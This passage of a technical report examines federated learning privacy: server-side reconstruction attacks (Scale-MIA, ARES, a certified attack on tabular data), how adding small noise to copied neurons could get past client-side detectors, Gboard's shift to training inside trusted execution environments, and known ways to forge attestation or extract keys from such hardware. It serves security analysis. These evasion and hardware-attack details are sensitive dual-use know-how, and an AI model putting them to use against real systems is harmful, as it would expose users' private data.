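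Copied neurons are easier to disguise. In a layer with 512 inputs, adding random noise of 0.0001 to every weight puts two copies about 0.003 apart. That is three times the threshold for diversity, although the noise is less than 1% of a typical weight in such a layer. The distance test fails because its threshold does not scale with the weights. The noise also makes the rows independent, so the rank ratio rises to 1. It would make the reconstructions somewhat worse, because the server's subtractions would no longer cancel exactly. A search for nearly parallel rows would still expose the copies, as it would in the attack of Fowl and colleagues.

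The loss detector should still catch this disguised version of Scale-MIA in the middle of training, because a layer of near-identical neurons classifies badly. It might miss the attack in the first round. A server that chooses the starting model, adds a little noise and attacks in that round could well get past all three detectors.

The comparison over time also has a weakness, because each model the client accepts becomes the basis for the next comparison. If the server shortened the gradients by 45% in each round, they would be at 9% of their original length after four rounds, but the client would never see a drop of more than half, and the spread of the lengths would give only one sign. SEER trained its model in one go, and the client's own training between rounds might undo gradual changes. A client could guard against slow changes by keeping an older model as well as the latest one,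 but this would cause more false alarms.

### Two attacks from 2026

Two newer attacks also keep the model's design intact. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) starts as Scale-MIA does, by recovering the inputs to an existing linear layer. It then rebuilds the image without a trained decoder, so the server needs no pictures resembling the client's. Most photographs can be built from only a few of the wave patterns used in image compression, so the server searches for the combination of the fewest patterns that fits the recovered numbers.

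On CIFAR-10, with batches of 64, ARES averaged 90.5 decibels, compared with 28.5 for Scale-MIA. Anything above 90 decibels is an exact copy for practical purposes. With batches of 256, the figures were 37.1 and 27.1. The networks had only four layers.

Gong and colleagues tested the attack against noise, quantisation, pruning, altered training images and secure aggregation. For secure aggregation, they sent each client a different model, as LOKI does. Checking that all clients have the same model would stop this version of the attack. They didn't test the attack against clients inspecting the model.

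Such a check should find several signs of ARES. The linear layer has identical rows, which give a diversity of 0 and the lowest possible rank ratio. In an image classifier, the convolutions from the second layer onwards pass their input through unchanged. Garov and colleagues' filter check, as described, would miss this because it covers only the first convolution, which ARES gives ordinary random weights. Extending it to every convolution should expose the attack. In a network made only of linear layers, the first layer has varied rows and only its ordered biases look unusual, but the second layer has identical rows.

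Diana and colleagues built the other attack in April 2026 to certify its own results. It targets networks that start with a linear layer and again gives all the neurons in that layer the same weights. Each gap between two neighbouring thresholds marks out a slice of the possible records. The server divides the occupied slices more finely in each round, until each contains one record.

To recognise that moment, the server changes the later layers between rounds, which changes how much each record contributes to the gradient. Suppose a slice contains the records (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the server first recovers the blend (2, 3). In the next round it adds a threshold inside the slice. If the records now fall on different sides, it might get (4, 0) and (0, 1), which it can scale and add to give (2, 3). If they are still together, it gets a single new blend, say (1, 4), and no multiple of that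 gives (2, 3). When records have many columns, a false match is practically impossible.

When a client trained on 2,048 census records at once, the attack recovered all of them within 11 rounds and certified them by the twelfth, with no false records. An earlier attack of the same type needed 20 rounds, even with the most favourable setting. The newer attack was less accurate when the client took multiple local steps per round. When a client went through 1,024 records five times per round in batches of 128, the server had about 259 correct records and 27 false ones after 30 rounds.

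Diana and colleagues assume that clients use the received model "without verification", so they didn't test their attack against any checks. The first Salerno detector should flag it immediately. All 1,000 neurons in the first layer have identical weights, and in the first round their biases are evenly spaced in ascending order. In their experiments, the later layers contain only positive weights, though Diana and colleagues note that a server could mix the signs to make the weights look more natural.

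This would close part of the gap for tabular models, where the earlier checks were weakest. The slightly tilted weights of Boenisch and colleagues would probably still pass, because each neuron has its own independent weights. The Salerno tests didn't include that attack. The client also has at least two chances to catch the verifiable attack, because the server must send copied neurons in every round and its certificate needs at least two rounds. If the client refuses the second tampered model, the server can't confirm the records it has recovered.

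## Google's keyboard models: from hidden updates to verified servers

Weight and gradient checks let a client look for signs that the server has cheated. Google now takes a different approach with Gboard, its phone keyboard, by making the server prove which program it will run before a phone sends anything. Gboard has many millions of users, and Google has published unusually detailed accounts of both its old and new training systems. Almost all the evidence about these systems comes from Google itself.

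### Training on the phone

Gboard uses small language models to suggest the next word and to rank its guesses at the word being typed. Google first tried training them with federated learning in 2017, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). In the older system, phones that were charging and on Wi-Fi ran FedAvg on what their users had typed.

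*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights and vocabularies of 10,000 to 30,000 words. The models use one table to read words and another to predict them. With this design, a single unprotected update reveals which words a user typed.

Google relied mainly on internal rules to keep its staff from reading such updates. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that a separate team ran the aggregation service, which combined updates immediately and never logged individual ones. Changes to the service needed code review, and access needed approval from more than one person.

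Secure aggregation hides each phone's update behind cryptographic masks that cancel in the sum. Xu and colleagues used it for only two of the more than twenty language models they trained, partly because it slowed training. Their analysis also assumes that the server follows the protocol, so it doesn't cover a server that sends out altered models so that only one phone contributes to the sum.

### Noise that carries over between rounds

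DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from choosing participants at random, which a server can't do when phones connect and disconnect unpredictably. Gboard instead uses DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which doesn't need random selection. Each phone clips its update to a fixed maximum length. The server then adds noise to the running total of updates since training began, and correlates the noise across rounds.

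The basic scheme groups the rounds into pairs, fours, eights and so on, and draws one piece of noise for each single round and each group. The total after seven rounds consists of a group of four, a pair and a single round, so it contains three pieces of noise instead of seven. After 1,023 rounds, it contains ten. Each piece must be larger than in DP-SGD without random selection, because a phone's update counts towards several groups, but the total is still much less noisy.

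Large rounds also help. Xu and colleagues averaged 6,500 updates with noise of 7 times the clipping length. This is about as accurate as averaging 500 updates with noise of 0.54 times that length, but it hides any one phone's update far better.

The guarantee weakens each time the same phone contributes, so a timer on the phone kept it out of training for a set period after each contribution. This period was one day in the first private model and up to six days in some later ones. The table shows some of the published budgets for next-word models. They are given in ρ, a measure related to ε that also appeared in the September 2026 result on reconstruction, and cover all the data on one phone rather than a single example.

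| Model | Phones, estimated | Fewest rounds between contributions | Most contributions per phone | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 54 | 8 | 1.86 |
| English (US) | 13 million | 371 | 7 | 1.31 |
| German | 3.24 million | 212 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 909 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 526 | 3 | 0.35 |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 million | 622 | 2 | 0.25 |

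For a different set of Gboard models, Xu and colleagues report that a ρ of 0.32 corresponded to an ε of 5.1 and a ρ of 0.89 to an ε of 9.0, with δ at one in ten billion. Small populations get the weakest guarantees. With 6,500 phones in each round, the 830,000 phones in Portugal would all have been used after 128 rounds, even with perfect scheduling.

Because the server adds this noise itself, the budgets limit what outsiders can learn from the model but not what the server can learn.

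### What users had to take on trust

Users could switch the training off. With substantial effort, they could also inspect the software on their phones to see whether it applied secure aggregation. According to Daly and colleagues, users couldn't verify what ran on the server, so they couldn't tell whether it added noise.

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that an operator has a reason to add less noise than it promises, because noise makes the model worse. They cite a report that one component of Apple's system ran with differential privacy disabled. That may have been a mistake, but users can't detect missing noise on a server, whether it is accidental or deliberate.

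### Sending the data itself

The 2023 white paper on Gboard raised the possibility of sending raw data to trusted hardware. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google then used such a system to find new words that people were typing. On 2 October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced a version that trains models.

The phone now encrypts and uploads its training data instead of computing a gradient, and Google's servers do the training inside trusted execution environments. The system uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which encrypt a virtual machine's memory and isolate the machine from the rest of the server. Both also provide attestation, which lets a remote party check what software is running. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that only a genuine chip should have.

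The chain of trust from phone to model has six steps:

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public transparency log, which anyone can inspect. The policy contains the full text of the Python training program and hashes of the software that may run it, from the firmware upwards. The source code is public too, so outsiders can rebuild the software and compare the hashes.
2. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in trusted execution environments. It checks that the log contains both the access policy and the key service's software.
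3. The phone encrypts its data, binds it cryptographically to the policy, and uploads it.
4. When training is due to start, a server called the root sends its attestation to the key service. The key service releases the decryption keys only if the attested software matches the policy.
5. The root divides the work among other servers. It checks the attestation of each one before it sends anything, and communicates with them over encrypted channels.
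6. The program trains the model with a newer form of DP-FTRL and releases only noisy checkpoints. In the published example of a policy, the program stops with an error if ρ would exceed 0.58.

If Google later removed the line that adds the noise, the root software would not run the altered program, because it runs only the program in the policy. A modified root would have a different hash and get no keys. Google could publish a new policy with the altered program, but that policy would apply only to data that phones upload afterwards, and anyone could read it in the log.

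Google can keep some of the process secret, including any settings it loads while the program runs and any proprietary step it applies to each user's data. Neither has to weaken the guarantee, provided that the public part of the program limits each phone's influence afterwards.

If a program crashed and then released the same checkpoint again with fresh noise, the operator could average the two versions and remove some of the noise. The key service therefore records the latest release. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, releases a checkpoint every ten, and fails in round 206. It may resume from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier, because it would then release the checkpoint for round 200 again.

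The decryption keys also expire, after 30 days in one example, but Daly and colleagues say the key service enforces the expiry only on a best-effort basis.

### Old and new compared

Many more phones contributed to training in the new system. In the old one, a Japanese model trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available to Google's servers in that time, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. In the new system, 17.8 million phones uploaded data in about six days, and the training used all of it.

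Both versions had room for 19.5 million contributions (3,000 rounds of 6,500). The old system therefore used each contributing phone 2.3 times on average, and the new one 1.1 times. With all the data in advance, the program can space each phone's contributions as widely as possible, so it needs less noise.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones contributing to the Japanese model | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
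| English model after 5,000 rounds: most contributions per phone | 8 | 3 |
| English model after 5,000 rounds: fewest rounds between contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| English model after 5,000 rounds: noise needed for a ρ of 0.232, in clipping lengths | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| English model in the live test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| English model in the live test: ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |

The live test compared a newly trained English model with the existing one, on 3.5 million phones each. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. The test therefore shows equal performance with a third of the privacy budget, but not the better accuracy that Daly and colleagues also report for the new system. Google could presumably improve accuracy by adding less noise, which would give up some of the privacy gain.

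The models are still small, with at most 10 million weights, and the experiments used as few as 14 machines. Training a large language model this way would be slow without graphics processors that have their own trusted mode. Ge and colleagues found that training language models entirely inside a processor's trusted environment took eight to nine times as long as ordinary private training on graphics processors.

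### What an attacker can still reconstruct

Most reconstruction attacks need a client's update or a sum of updates without added noise. In the new system, Google gets neither unless the hardware's security is broken. It sees only the noisy checkpoints, so differential privacy now limits what Google can reconstruct, as well as what outsiders can.

With a budget of ρ, the checkpoints can reveal at most ρ/ln 2 bits, on average, about everything one phone contributed. That is 0.31 bits for the new English model and 0.92 for the old one, compared with 13.3 bits in a random four-digit PIN. The calculation assumes that no other phone has the same text, which is not always true of messages.

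The operator would gain little by tampering with the model. Even if it loaded a starting model prepared like SEER's, the program would still clip each phone's contribution and add noise. Fake phones wouldn't help either, because the program adds all the noise inside the trusted environment, so there is no share for a phone to leave out.

A phone checks only that the log contains the program, not that the program protects privacy. The appendix to the paper by Daly and colleagues includes an example program that sums values from phones and adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 to disguise the total. If the true sum is 100, the output lies between 90 and 110. If one more phone contributes a 5, the output can be 113, which would be impossible without that phone. Anyone who sees 113 and knows the other values can tell that the phone took part. The example only demonstrates how programs read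 data and release results, but a real training program with the same flaw would pass all the automatic checks.

Someone therefore has to read the programs and understand the mathematics. Daly and colleagues explain how outside auditors could do this, but don't report that any have. The checks on the phone also run in software that Google supplies, so users have to trust that software or find someone who can inspect it.

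### How the hardware can fail

Google's own papers acknowledge that the hardware could fail. Daly and colleagues say that current trusted execution environments (TEEs) have known limitations. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which set out the architecture, promises confidentiality only "so long as the TEEs' confidentiality and integrity properties hold", and suggests that cryptographic protocols could later add a second line of defence.

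Forged attestation would do the most damage, because every step after the upload depends on attestation. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, forged it using only software on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, which let them forge valid reports for any firmware version. With such a report, an ordinary machine could pose as an approved one and obtain the decryption keys. Requiring recent firmware wouldn't prevent this, since a forged report can list any version. Daly and colleagues don't say which generation of AMD processors Google uses.

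Newer processors have been vulnerable to physical attacks. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that they could extract cryptographic keys from TDX and SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors among those affected.

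Shen and Qin note that the usual security model for this hardware excludes physical attacks. That makes sense for a company that rents servers and fears a remote intruder. It is harder to justify for Gboard, where users want protection from Google, which controls the machines. The guarantee against Google therefore depends partly on Google not physically tampering with its own servers.

Side channels are another weakness. The operator can't read the protected memory but can observe how the program uses it, for instance through delays or the order in which it requests blocks of memory. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) studied these leaks in AMD's systems, and *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied them in Intel's. Some of the researchers work at Google. Both papers point out that side channels usually fall outside the threat model, which leaves application developers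 to deal with them. Language models could be vulnerable because they look up a word by reading its row in a table, so the pattern of memory access may depend on what the user typed.

### The objection that data leaves the phone

In 2016, federated learning was defined by keeping the data on the phone. Gboard's new system doesn't meet that definition. Google's answer is a new definition, proposed in *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). Under it, a system is federated if clients control who may process their data, for what purpose and how anonymous the results must be, wherever the computation happens.

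There is a good argument for this change of definition, since keeping the data on the phone was never enough to keep it private. But the change doesn't settle whether the hardware deserves that much trust. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raises a related objection about messaging apps. A keyboard handles the same messages before the app encrypts them.

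The new system protects users better against a careless or dishonest operator, because changing the server's code is no longer enough to expose the data. It protects them less well against someone who can defeat the chips, who could read the training data directly, potentially from millions of phones, until the keys expire. In the old system, an insider who got past Google's controls would have seen individual updates for models without secure aggregation, and would still have had to reconstruct sentences from them.

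### Giving the hardware less to protect

Meta's system, described in *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), limits what a hardware failure exposes. Phones still compute the updates and add a random mask to each. A phone sends the masked update to an ordinary server and, after checking the software in a trusted environment, sends that environment only the mask's 16-byte seed. The trusted environment adds up the masks, and the server subtracts the total from the sum of the masked updates.

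The main reason for this design was speed. Huba and colleagues estimated that moving 1,000 updates of 20 megabytes into the trusted environment would take about 6.5 seconds, while the seeds total only 16 kilobytes. The design also means that someone who broke the hardware's security would get updates instead of raw text. Huba and colleagues used the system to train a model across nearly 100 million phones.

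Papaya also has a gap, because its trusted part checks the aggregation but not the model that phones receive. Phones train asynchronously, so they can't all be required to have the same model.

DP-FTRL reuses noise between rounds, so a server could restart a trusted environment from an old saved state, repeat a round with other phones, and compare the results to uncover the noise. Google prevents this with the record in its key service. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025), from the Japanese company LY Corporation, instead proposes that randomly chosen phones check the state before each round. The phones approve each state only once, and most of them must agree before the round can finish.

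Random selection keeps the server from filling the panel with colluding phones. For ten million phones and 10,000 rounds, Takagi and Hasegawa calculated panel sizes that keep the chance of successful cheating to one in 100 million, as long as not too many phones are corrupt. An audit takes about five kilobytes per phone. They built only a prototype, and its protection would fail if someone forged the attestation that phones use to check the server.

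### Attacks on live systems

Most published reconstruction attacks come from experiments in which the researchers control both the server and the clients. Neither the attack studies discussed so far nor Google's papers on Gboard document an attack on a live system.

The absence of reported attacks of this kind is weak evidence that none has happened. A passive server leaves no trace on a client's device, and an operator who read users' data in this way would have little reason to disclose it. Under Gboard's old system, outsiders could not have discovered an attack by inspecting the server. If somebody reads them, the new logs would reveal a program written to release private data, but they would not show that an operator had extracted the keys from the hardware.
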